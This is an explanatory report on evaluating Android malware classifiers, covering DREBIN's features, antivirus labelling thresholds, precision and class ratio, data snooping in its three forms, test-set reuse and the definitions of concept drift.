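# Data snooping and concept drift in the evaluation of machine-learning security classifiers

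## How a malware classifier is trained, split and scored

A machine-learning security classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell harmful files, network connections or messages from harmless ones. Researchers test one by holding back some of the examples, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the held-back part. The resulting score estimates how the classifier would do in use, and in security research it is often too high. One reason is data snooping, which means using information in training, tuning or selection that nobody would have in practice, such as files from the following year. Another is concept drift, which means that files change over time, as does the relation between what a file contains and whether it is malicious, so a classifier that is not updated becomes less accurate.

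Much of the research on both problems concerns Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) chose Android for *TESSERACT*, their study of bias in malware experiments, because the platform has a large public collection of dated apps and other groups can rebuild its detectors.

### From an app to a number

GoldDream is a trojan that records a phone's incoming text messages and sends what it collects to an outside server. An app that carries it comes, like every Android app, as an APK, an archive that holds the compiled code and a manifest, where the developer declares what the app needs from the phone. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced the detector DREBIN, which reads both the code and the manifest without running the app. This is called static analysis.

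DREBIN extracts eight kinds of string from the file. Four come from the manifest: the hardware and the permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for, such as the notice that the phone has finished starting up. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that are common in malware (reading the device's identity number, sending a text), and network addresses. Each distinct string is a feature, and the apps in the original experiments contained about 545,000 of them. DREBIN represents an app as a row of ones and zeros, one for each feature, with a one wherever the app contains the string. Nearly all the entries are zeros.

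The learning step uses a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary separating two classes with the widest possible margin. Its output is one weight *w* per feature. To judge an app *x*, DREBIN adds up the weights of the features present in it:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all features *s* in *x*

The classifier labels a sample as malware if *f*(*x*) is above a decision threshold *t*. For the GoldDream family, Arp and colleagues list the five features that contribute most to the score, averaged over the family's samples: a call that sends text messages (1.07), the hostname of the outside server (0.93), the permission to delete other packages (0.58), a listener for incoming texts (0.56) and a call that reads the subscriber's identity (0.53). Together they add 3.67 to the score on average.

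This also helps explain the detector's mistakes. Harmless apps that send texts and read personal data, and do little else, get the same weights and set off false alarms. DREBIN tends to miss Gappusin, a trojan that mostly downloads other malicious apps, because the trojan has too few suspicious features to cross the threshold.

DREBIN is old and simple, but it remains a standard point of comparison. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) includes it among five representative Android detectors. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain et al., 2025), a benchmark of about a million apps, uses DREBIN's feature types. The training data contains 9.69 million distinct features, and the benchmark keeps 4,561 after dropping those that vary little between apps.

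### Where the labels come from

Training the support vector machine requires labels showing which apps are malicious. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *ClarAVy* that an analyst may take hours or even days over a single malicious file, so labeling a hundred thousand apps by hand is impractical. Researchers instead use VirusTotal, a website that checks any submitted file with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services and displays each engine's verdict. The site does not settle disagreements between engines, and VirusTotal's *How it works* warns that engines sometimes flag harmless files.

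The researcher therefore needs a rule for turning many verdicts into one label. The usual rule is a labelling threshold, the minimum number of engines that must flag a file for it to count as malware. This threshold is separate from the decision threshold *t*, which applies to the classifier's own score. Arp and colleagues consulted ten named scanners and required two of them to agree. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as goodware (benign software) if no engine flagged it and as malware if four or more did. Haque and colleagues used the same rule seven years later. Other thresholds are also in use, up to 15 engines in one corpus that Chow and colleagues examined, and the choice affects how much drift a corpus appears to contain.

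In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year. Engines often changed their verdict on a file, and more than half of these flips reversed the next day. Labelling a file malicious only when a suitable number of engines flagged it removed most of this noise. A threshold of one engine did not, yet 50 of the 93 papers whose labelling method the researchers could identify had used it. The researchers also found groups of engines whose labels tend to change together, so four detections may not be four independent verdicts.

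The evidence for Android is similar. *Maat* (2020) found that, on one set of hand-labelled apps, thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one engine or of half the engines, though the accuracy of each rule changed within four months. A threshold of three or four engines therefore seems a sensible default, but it may not remain one.

Under the zero-or-four rule, an app that one to three engines flag gets no label, and Pendlebury and colleagues leave these apps out. They make up about 13% of AndroZoo, the collection behind most of this research. The exclusion is reasonable, since counting these apps as either class could handicap detectors designed with a different threshold. But Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, argue that uncertain cases must stay in the test data. A detector on a real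 phone cannot skip ambiguous apps, and a score that omits them measures performance only on the clear-cut ones.

AndroZoo, released in 2016, now holds 27,429,858 APKs from Google Play and other markets. For each app it publishes metadata that include several dates and the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged the file, so a researcher can draw a sample by label and by period without querying VirusTotal. The date stored inside the app's code file, once the obvious one for ordering apps in time, is now mostly unusable because the vast majority of Google Play apps carry a date of 1980, according to AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs*.

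### Malware families

Most malicious apps are variations on existing programs. A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. Joyce and colleagues define it more narrowly, as files that originate from the same source code. Malware authors add functions or repack a file to get past scanners, and each change produces a new file in the same family.

Family names also come from the antivirus engines and are messier than the verdicts. Joyce and colleagues give an invented scan report on one file from the Andromeda family. Six engines identify it correctly, but under four names (Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos). Two others give only a generic verdict, and the ninth names the wrong family. Tools such as ClarAVy and AVClass2, which Haque and colleagues used, split these labels into words, discard the generic ones, merge the aliases and then choose the best-supported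 name. The number of families reported for a dataset depends on how well the tool did this.

Malware families matter for evaluation because a few of them can dominate a dataset. In the DREBIN data, FakeInstaller, DroidKungFu, Plankton and Opfake supply about half of the 5,560 malicious apps. To test how much the detector relies on earlier examples of a family, Arp and colleagues removed one family at a time from the training data and found that DREBIN had difficulty detecting it. When they put just ten samples of the family back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent. They explained that members of a family are often the same repackaged app with slight changes.

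### Precision, recall and F1

Every verdict on a test app falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is malware that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is malware that it misses. A false positive (FP) is goodware that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is goodware that it lets through. The common measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malware that the classifier catches.
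- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of goodware that it flags by mistake.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged apps that really are malware.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either of them is low.

Recall looks only at malware and the false positive rate only at goodware. Precision mixes the two classes, so it depends on the class ratio, the proportion of malware to goodware in the test data. F1 inherits the dependence. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and a researcher tests it on two sets of 1,000 apps:

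| | 10% malware | 90% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malware / goodware | 100 / 900 | 900 / 100 |
| True positives | 80 | 720 |
| False negatives | 20 | 180 |
| False positives | 18 | 2 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Both columns show the same classifier. F1 is higher on the right because that set has very little goodware to flag by mistake. Labelling every app in it as malware would give an F1 of 0.95, higher than the classifier's. If malware made up 1% of apps, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.29, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false.

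Pendlebury and colleagues saw this pattern with real detectors. As they gradually removed goodware from a test set, recall stayed flat while precision and F1 rose. MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions call which, had a published F1 of up to 0.99, from an experiment in which 86% of the apps were malware. With 10% malware in both training and test data, they measured 0.83 and attributed most of the difference to the class ratio. They chose 10% because estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps range from 6% to 18.8%.

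Designers can freely choose the ratio of malware to benign samples in the training data, unlike in the test data, to make the classifier flag more or fewer samples as malware. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each so that models would train on a wide range of malware. Their test data have the same mixture, so their F1 scores are not directly comparable with scores from test data containing 10% malware.

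### Dividing the data

A classifier has to be tested on apps it has not seen, because one that memorised its training apps would score perfectly on them and might be useless on anything else. The simplest method is a random split, which assigns apps to the training and test sets by chance, regardless of date. Arp and colleagues put 66% of their apps into training and 33% into the test, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Their classifier, DREBIN, caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. About 4% of the apps in their dataset were malware, so these rates give a precision of roughly 0.81.

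In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data at random into *k* equal parts, often ten, trains the classifier on all but one and scores it on the part left out. After *k* rounds, each with a different part left out, every app has been tested once, and the reported score is the average across rounds.

Settings such as the decision threshold *t* often have to be chosen too. Choosing the value that scores best on the test set would inflate the test score, because the choice would depend on the same apps used to check it. The usual remedy is to compare settings on a validation set, a third portion of the data, and leave the test set untouched until the end. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends keeping a final test set even when cross-validation replaces the validation set. Malware papers have often reported the cross-validation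 average itself as their main result.

Random splits and ordinary k-fold assume that all samples come from the same process and that each sample is independent of earlier ones. The scikit-learn guide says this rarely holds in practice and suggests two alternatives. If samples come in groups, such as several measurements from each medical patient, no group should appear in both the training and test sets. Malware families are groups in this sense. If the process changes with time, the training samples should be older than the test samples.

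A temporal split divides the dataset by date, so that every training sample is older than every test sample. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on apps from 2014, tested month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016, and defined formal conditions that a fair temporal split has to meet. Any validation set comes from the later part of the training period.

The split determines what a test score estimates. The DREBIN dataset contains 69 samples of the GoldDream trojan. A random split puts about 46 of them into training, so the classifier is tested on the other 23 after training on their close relatives. A temporal split with its cut just before the first GoldDream sample would leave all 69 for the test. The features, labels and learning method would be the same in both experiments. The first score estimates how DREBIN does on apps drawn from the same mixture as its training data, and the second estimates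 how it does on a trojan that did not exist when training ended.

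## Data snooping and its three forms

A random split of the GoldDream samples puts 46 examples of the trojan in the classifier's training set, but in real use the classifier would have to catch the trojan without having seen one. Arp and colleagues call this data snooping, which they define in *Dos and Don'ts* as training a model with data that is typically not available in practice. They list it among ten common pitfalls of machine learning in security. Their examples also include choosing features, tuning settings and cleaning the test set using information that the person building the detector would not have had at that point.

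### An older idea from economics

Econometricians used the term long before security researchers did. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines it as using a set of data more than once for inference or model selection. Anyone who tries enough forecasting models on the same price history will find one that fits by luck. White compares this to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half the people on a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. After several months, a sizeable group has seen only correct predictions and may pay for more. White traces the concern to 1933, when the economist Alfred Cowles used simulations to check whether investment advisers did better than chance. Economists are especially exposed to data snooping because, according to *Dangers of Data-Driven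 Inference* (1998), they typically cannot generate new data to test a theory that the old data suggested.

White's remedy is a statistical test that takes the search into account. Suppose a researcher has tried *l* models, and *f*ₖ is the margin by which model *k* beats a benchmark. The hypothesis under test is that even the best of them has no real advantage:

max E(*f*ₖ) ≤ 0, over *k* = 1, …, *l*

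The test resamples the data many times to estimate how large a margin the best of *l* useless models would show by chance, then compares the selected model's margin with that estimate. It requires the results of every model tried, including those from other people's searches if those searches influenced the choice.

Econometricians disagree about whether data snooping is a fault. Spanos (2000) argued that, within his own approach to modelling, it is a legitimate procedure that makes empirical evidence more reliable. Both views can apply in machine learning, because researchers may look at the training data as often as they like.

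White's definition depends on whether data is reused, while Arp and colleagues' depends on whether the training data would be available in practice. Someone who splits a malware corpus at random, trains once and tests once has not reused any data, but has still snooped under Arp and colleagues' definition if the training set contains apps newer than the test apps.

### Test, temporal and selective snooping

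Arp and colleagues divide data snooping into three forms, and their appendix lists eight types under them.

Test snooping means using the test set for anything before the final evaluation. Feature selection is an easy way to do it by accident. Suppose that, before splitting the data, a researcher reduces DREBIN's 545,000 strings to the 5,000 that best separate malware from goodware. Among so many strings, some correlate with the labels by chance. Ranking them on all the apps favours strings whose chance correlation also holds in the test apps, which inflates the classifier's test score. Ranking them on the training apps alone would avoid this, because a chance correlation there would give a string no advantage on the test apps.

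Cross-validation can go wrong in a similar way. If a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation for each of twenty settings and reports the best average, they have used every app both to choose the setting and to evaluate it.

The other two types of test snooping happen in preprocessing. Tf-idf, a common normalisation method, gives more weight to strings that are frequent in one file but rare in the collection. If the count of files includes the test apps, the weights carry information about them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, such as a machine instruction. A neural network learns it from the contexts in which the token appears. A vulnerability detector whose embeddings were learned from the whole dataset has already processed the test functions, though without their labels. Arp and colleagues found that computing tf-idf weights or embeddings over the whole dataset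 was a common mistake.

Temporal snooping means ignoring the order of the data in time. In the GoldDream split, for example, the classifier can learn the hostname of the trojan's server from late samples and then use it to detect early ones. A later section covers the experiment in which Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of temporal snooping on malware detectors. Arp and colleagues also count the use of ageing datasets as temporal snooping. Anyone who designs a detector today and tests it on the DREBIN data can know from years of papers which families dominate that data and which features catch them, information that nobody had when the apps were new.

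Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that would be unavailable in practice, for instance by removing outliers based on statistics of the training and test sets combined. One type is cherry-picking, such as dropping apps that too few antivirus scanners flag. The other is survivorship bias. For example, some detectors run each app in a controlled environment and record what it does. If a researcher discards the apps that crash or do nothing there, the evaluation leaves out apps that a deployed detector would receive.

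### Errors that look similar

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. An untouched test set exposes overfitting because the model scores lower on it. Snooping compromises the test set, so the score may not drop. For example, a researcher sees one model's test score and uses it to choose the next model. Neither model has trained on the test data, but the researcher's choices now depend on it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting, which is another name for test snooping.

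Sampling bias means the data misrepresent the real problem, and spurious correlations are shortcuts that separate the classes but are unrelated to the task. Arp and colleagues showed both in one experiment. They trained DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846 and F1 from 0.970 to 0.886, while accuracy barely changed. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned which market an app came from. That would have inflated the score even if nobody had looked at the test set early.

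Biased parameter selection is the use of settings that depend on the test set, such as a decision threshold *t* chosen from the test results. Arp and colleagues call it a special case of data snooping but list it as a separate pitfall because it can easily inflate results. A validation set is enough to prevent it, whereas other kinds of snooping can remain even when training and test files are strictly separated.

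To tell these errors apart, a researcher can freeze the classifier, collect new files by the same method and score the classifier on them. If the test set guided the researcher's choices, the score should fall, because the new files did not influence those choices. The score should also fall after temporal snooping if malware has changed since the training period. Sampling bias can go undetected because new malware from the same Chinese markets would be just as easy to tell from Google Play apps.

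### Hard cases

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues leave out apps that one to three antivirus engines flag. Arp and colleagues regard removing uncertain cases from the test data as a variation of both sampling bias and data snooping. Three of Arp's co-authors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, had also co-written *TESSERACT*.

For test data, the definition supports the stricter view. An evaluation needs labels to score the classifier's predictions, but using them to choose the test apps relies on information that is unavailable in practice, since nobody knows in advance which new apps the engines will disagree about. Leaving doubtful apps out of the training data is fine, because a company building a detector can look up the verdicts and do the same.

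Antivirus engines revise their verdicts over time, so Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until labels are stable. That is sensible for test labels, but a researcher who trains on today's verdicts for apps from 2014 is using labels that nobody had in 2014, which is a mild form of temporal snooping.

Data snooping is harder to judge when a method is designed on a well-known public dataset. Even if the training and test files are perfectly separated, the researcher's knowledge of the test data will still leak into the design. Taken literally, the definition would then cover most research on public data, so it seems better to treat this as a matter of degree. Testing on the DREBIN data because everyone else does is a minor problem, but dropping a feature because earlier papers found it useless on those same test apps is close to selecting features on the test set. Arp and colleagues ask researchers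 to add experiments on more recent data, but not to abandon well-known datasets.

With large language models, snooping may happen before the researcher starts, because the model's developer may have scraped the test data during pre-training. A vulnerability detector built on such a model may be tested on functions from GitHub that the model has already been trained on, and the researcher often cannot check. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and judged this kind of leakage present, partly present or likely in 47 of them (65%). Of those 47, 27 were rated only "likely", typically because the test data had been public before the model's training cutoff.

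### How common it is

*Chasing Shadows* followed an audit in *Dos and Don'ts*, for which Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. The sample covers malware, network intrusion, vulnerability discovery and several other topics, and includes *TESSERACT* and the papers on DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

Two of six reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. They used only the paper and its own code or data, and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. If a paper had corrected a bias or narrowed its claims to allow for it, they marked the pitfall as absent. They revised the criteria twice, each time going back over all the completed reviews. Before any disputes were settled, their agreement measured 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance,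 and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

Data snooping was at least partly present in 73% of the papers, and only sampling bias, at 90%, was more common. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the authors discussed only 22% of the instances. Snooping was one of the harder pitfalls to rule out, because some papers do not explain how the data was split or normalised.

The 73% comes from papers that Arp and colleagues chose as representative examples, not from a random sample. The category of snooping is also broad, ranging from tuning on the test set to relying on an old corpus. The audit therefore shows that most of these papers contained some snooping, but not that most of their scores were badly inflated.

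Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 authors of the audited papers and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All 49 agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they named 2.77. Of the respondents, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid, which Arp and colleagues took as a sign that the field needs clearer definitions. Authors who reply to such a survey are probably more sympathetic to its message than those who do not.

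### How much it inflates scores

Arp and colleagues did not measure the effect of snooping; their four case studies deal with other pitfalls. In the Android study, they deliberately ignored dates and referred readers to earlier work, including *TESSERACT*.

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of data snooping by fine-tuning language models to detect vulnerable code and deliberately leaking part of the test data into the fine-tuning data. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked.

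The widest comparison comes from outside security. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran controlled experiments on 2,047 two-class datasets, mostly public benchmarks, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features. For each dataset, he compared the AUC of a correct workflow with that of a workflow containing one deliberate mistake, using the same five folds. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

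| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Normalising on all the data | 0.000 |
| Selecting features on all the data, few features per row | 0.001 |
| Selecting features on all the data, more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Duplicating 10% of test rows in the training data | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Picking the best of ten configurations on the test set | 0.040 |
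| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Ignoring time order, where it is genuine | 0.023 |

Normalisation, which textbooks warn about most, made no measurable difference, while picking winners on the test set made a large difference. However, in a second experiment the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 with random forests and nothing with logistic regression, which gives the same result for every seed. The gain from picking configurations is measured against a configuration chosen at random, so part of it is real because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the gain at the typical dataset size but only about 8% at 100,000 rows.

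That last point is mildly reassuring for large malware corpora, but less so when the malicious class is small. DREBIN has well over 100,000 apps, but only 5,560 are malicious, and many of those are near copies of one another. Feature selection may also matter more in security than the first rows of the table suggest, because DREBIN has several features for every app. Roth found gains of up to 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows.

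Roth's test of time order is the part of his study closest to temporal snooping. He searched 1,853 datasets for time columns and found 14 outside finance with genuine timestamps. On each he compared random folds with walk-forward evaluation, which trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones. Walk-forward evaluation also trains on less data in its early rounds, which lowers the score regardless of time order. To remove this effect, he ran a third version with training sets of the same sizes but shuffled rows. The gap between the shuffled and ordered versions averaged 0.023. It was −0.006 on 92 currency datasets, where he expected no exploitable pattern, and 0.002 on 23 datasets whose time columns turned out to be spurious.

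The average gap of 0.023 is unreliable. The gap was positive on only eight of the 14 datasets. The largest, for credit card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 transactions but 0.013 on the full 284,000. If the average used the 0.12 figure, that one dataset supplied over a third of it. Fraud is also the closest of Roth's named examples to malware, since fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. Most of the other datasets have no such opponent, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of temporal snooping in security.

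### Does reusing a public test set matter?

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that an analyst can, in principle, overfit substantially to a test set after evaluating on it relatively few times. Researchers in image classification have reused the same few test sets for years, but there is surprisingly little evidence that this has caused harm.

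Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two famous image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To find out why, they split the change in error into three parts:

*L*(S) − *L*(S′) = [*L*(S) − *L*(D)] + [*L*(D) − *L*(D′)] + [*L*(D′) − *L*(S′)]

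Here *L* is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations behind them. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set. The second is a difference between the populations, such as harder images. The last is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images and so cannot explain the drop.

The newest models lost the least accuracy, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning were to blame, since they came after the most tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely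 explanation. Roth cites the same drop as evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores, a reading Recht and colleagues reject.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites similar evidence from a study of Kaggle competitions, which found no significant adaptive overfitting in classification contests. The title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers an explanation. If models tend to get the same images right and wrong, testing a hundred models is more like testing a few.

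Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image and three language tasks, and selected the best of 30 configurations on either a validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set raised the average score for all 40 combinations of model and task, but in 35 of them the rise was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test set, the top model never changed. When only one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, that model overtook a rival it should not have in 18 of the 40 combinations. The same unfair comparison arises whenever a paper tunes its own detector on the test data and copies the baselines' scores from papers that did not.

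The narrow point probably carries over to security, in that the ranking of detectors on an old corpus may well survive a lot of reuse. But there are several reasons to expect less protection against overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes* argues that many classes make a test set harder to overfit, and malware detection usually has two. Fregonara and colleagues' results fit this. The gains were at most 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1.3 to 2.8 on a two-class language task, though their language datasets are also much smaller.

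Public security datasets can also contain flaws that classifiers exploit. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites earlier work showing that decision trees trained on popular intrusion datasets relied on details such as port numbers and subnets instead of learning how attack traffic behaves. If researchers reuse such datasets and keep the methods with the best scores, they will tend to keep the ones that exploit those details.

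The biggest difference is time. Recht and colleagues took their new ImageNet images from the same source and a similar period as the originals so that nothing else would change. The malware equivalent would be a fresh sample of apps from the same markets and months as the DREBIN data, labeled by the same ten scanners as they were then. That experiment could show whether researchers had overfitted to the DREBIN test apps, but not how well their detectors would work on this year's malware, which is what a user cares about. The image studies provide no evidence about that either.

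*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and using each one as a validation set after a round of evaluation. Malware researchers can readily do this because AndroZoo provides dates for its apps and the number of antivirus scanners that flagged each one. A group can tune its detector on last year's test set, then test the finished version once on apps that have appeared since.

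## Concept drift and what can be mistaken for it

Detectors usually score lower on apps that appeared after their training data, and security papers tend to attribute the drop to concept drift. The drop can have several causes, some of which involve no change in the apps.

### The joint distribution and its parts

Let *x* be the row of ones and zeros that DREBIN makes from an app, and *y* the app's label, malware or goodware. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability that an app picked at random from those in circulation has that row and that label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this distribution the concept. Drift occurs between times *t* and *u* when

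Pₜ(*x*, *y*) ≠ Pᵤ(*x*, *y*)

The inequality concerns the distributions that apps come from, so two samples that differ only by chance are not a case of drift. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*∣*x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x*∣*y*)

P(*x*) is the frequency of each feature row, whatever the label. P(*y*∣*x*) is the probability of each label for an app with those features. P(*y*) is the class ratio, and P(*x*∣*y*) is the mix of features within malware or within goodware.

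*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines covariate shift as a change in P(*x*) while P(*y*∣*x*) stays fixed, and prior probability shift as a change in P(*y*) while P(*x*∣*y*) stays fixed. Many authors call any change in P(*x*) virtual drift and any change in P(*y*∣*x*) real drift.

The components rarely move alone. Webb and colleagues point out that P(*y*) cannot change unless P(*x*) or P(*y*∣*x*) changes too. Suppose a market has 1,000 apps and the only feature is whether an app sends text messages, which 60% of malware and 10% of goodware do. Then the share of malware doubles:

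| | 10% malware | 20% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that sends texts | 60 | 120 |
| Goodware that sends texts | 90 | 80 |
| P(sends texts) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| P(malware∣sends texts) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Malware and goodware behave exactly as before, yet P(*x*), P(*y*) and P(*y*∣*x*) have all changed, and the best guess about a text-sending app has switched from harmless to malicious. P(*y*∣*x*) would have stayed fixed only if the features completely determined the label.

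### Two meanings of the term

Some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in P(*y*∣*x*). *Frouros* (2022), a software library for detecting drift, does this and calls a change in P(*x*) data drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of network attacks, makes the same distinction, saying that data drift changes how often behaviours occur, while concept drift redefines the behaviours. Webb and colleagues use the term for any change in the joint distribution, as do *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026).

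Papers that define concept drift narrowly and papers that define it broadly both cite Gama and colleagues. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) attributes the narrow definition to them, while Webb and colleagues attribute the broad one to them. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, gives the narrow definition in its introduction and the broad one two sections later.

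The narrow meaning is important because a change in P(*x*) can be noticed in a stream of new apps without labels, while a change in P(*y*∣*x*) alone cannot. In practice, though, the components are hard to separate. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) say in *Transcending Transcend* that it can be extremely difficult to work out how much error each kind of shift caused, and that security researchers therefore call all of them concept drift. From here on, this report uses "concept drift" in that broad sense and names the component when a claim is about only one.

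### Drift and time decay

Drift is a property of the data, and it can happen even if no one has trained a classifier. Time decay is the fall in a fixed classifier's performance that drift causes, so it also depends on the classifier and the metric used to measure performance.

Drift can leave DREBIN's scores unchanged because the detector adds up weights it learned in training, and a string that first appears in 2016 has no weight in a detector trained on apps from 2014. If harmless apps adopt a new Android function and are otherwise unchanged, P(*x*) changes but every verdict stays the same. A new permission requested almost only by malware would not change the old detector's verdicts either, although a retrained detector could do better.

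Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, or stay the same while the best possible model changes. They also show that virtual drift, a change in P(*x*) alone, can mean that no single support vector machine does well in both periods. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that such a change does not affect the decision boundary, which is true of the ideal boundary between the classes. A straight boundary, however, is a compromise, and the best compromise depends on where the apps are concentrated. Decision trees avoid this problem because they can fit each region separately. That result is about the best possible tree, so a tree trained on few apps of some kind can still fail on them.

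### Six test cases

| Change | Drift? | What moves | Effect on a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new malware family spreads | Yes | P(*x*), sometimes P(*y*∣*x*) | Recall falls if the family looks unfamiliar |
| An old family returns after years | Yes | P(*x*) | Little harm if the family was in the training data |
| A new Android version changes benign apps | Yes | P(*x*), sometimes P(*y*∣*x*) | False alarms may rise |
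| Antivirus vendors revise their labels | Not if they are correcting mistakes | The recorded labels | Score moves either way |
| The share of malware rises | Yes | P(*y*), usually with the other two | Recall holds, F1 rises |
| An attacker alters one file | No | Nothing | One verdict changes |

A new malware family counts as drift once its samples are part of the apps in circulation. A single strange app is an outlier, which Webb and colleagues treat as a separate problem. If the family's samples contain strings that no earlier app had, P(*x*) changes because new feature vectors appear. Barbero and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the family's features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps. Feature vectors that used to indicate goodware now sometimes indicate malware, so P(*y*∣*x*) changes.

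How a new malware family affects a detector's score depends on how closely it resembles the families in the training data. A new trojan that sends texts and reads the subscriber's identity would have two of the features that DREBIN weights most heavily for GoldDream, so DREBIN might well detect it on its first day. A classifier that has to name the family cannot succeed, because the new family is not among its labels.

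Webb and colleagues distinguish the magnitude of drift, which is the distance between the distributions at two dates, from its path length, which adds up all the movement in between. If a malware family disappears in 2015 and returns in 2018 in its old proportions, the magnitude from 2014 to 2018 could be zero even though the path is long. A detector trained in 2014 would recover when the family returned, while one trained only on apps from 2016 and 2017 might miss it. The family may also only seem to return because somebody uploaded an old file late, in which case the apparent drift comes from the choice of timestamp.

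*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes updates to Android's functions and new features in benign apps as a source of virtual drift, and the evolution of malware as the source of real drift. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not follow from the definitions, because changes in benign apps can also cause real drift. If benign apps start to use a function that only malware used before, an app with that function becomes less likely to be malicious, so P(*y*∣*x*) changes.

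Alam and colleagues found that detectors were consistently less confident about malware than about benign apps, and concluded that malware drifts more. They are probably right, but confidence is a property of the detector, so the finding is direct evidence only of the detectors' decay.

Revised labels can be mistaken for concept drift even when the files have not changed. Zhu and colleagues had antivirus engines rescan the same files every day, and fewer than one in ten files kept the same label from every engine throughout, mainly because the engines were updated. *Maat* adds that VirusTotal reports also change when the service adds or removes a scanner.

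In Haque and colleagues' benchmark, VirusTotal now shows 2,985 of the 369,906 apps labeled malicious as benign. That is under 1% overall, but 5.2% for apps from 2017 and 3.2% for those from 2018. The same detection of one of these apps counts as a true positive under the old label and a false positive under the new one.

Correcting a mistaken label changes an app's record but not the app. But if vendors decide that a certain kind of aggressive advertising now counts as malware, the meaning of the label has changed, and so has P(*y*∣*x*). Webb and colleagues give a similar example, in which a change in tax law alters which taxpayers are compliant. If a dataset contains only verdicts, its users cannot tell whether a label changed because a mistake was corrected or because the definition of malware changed.

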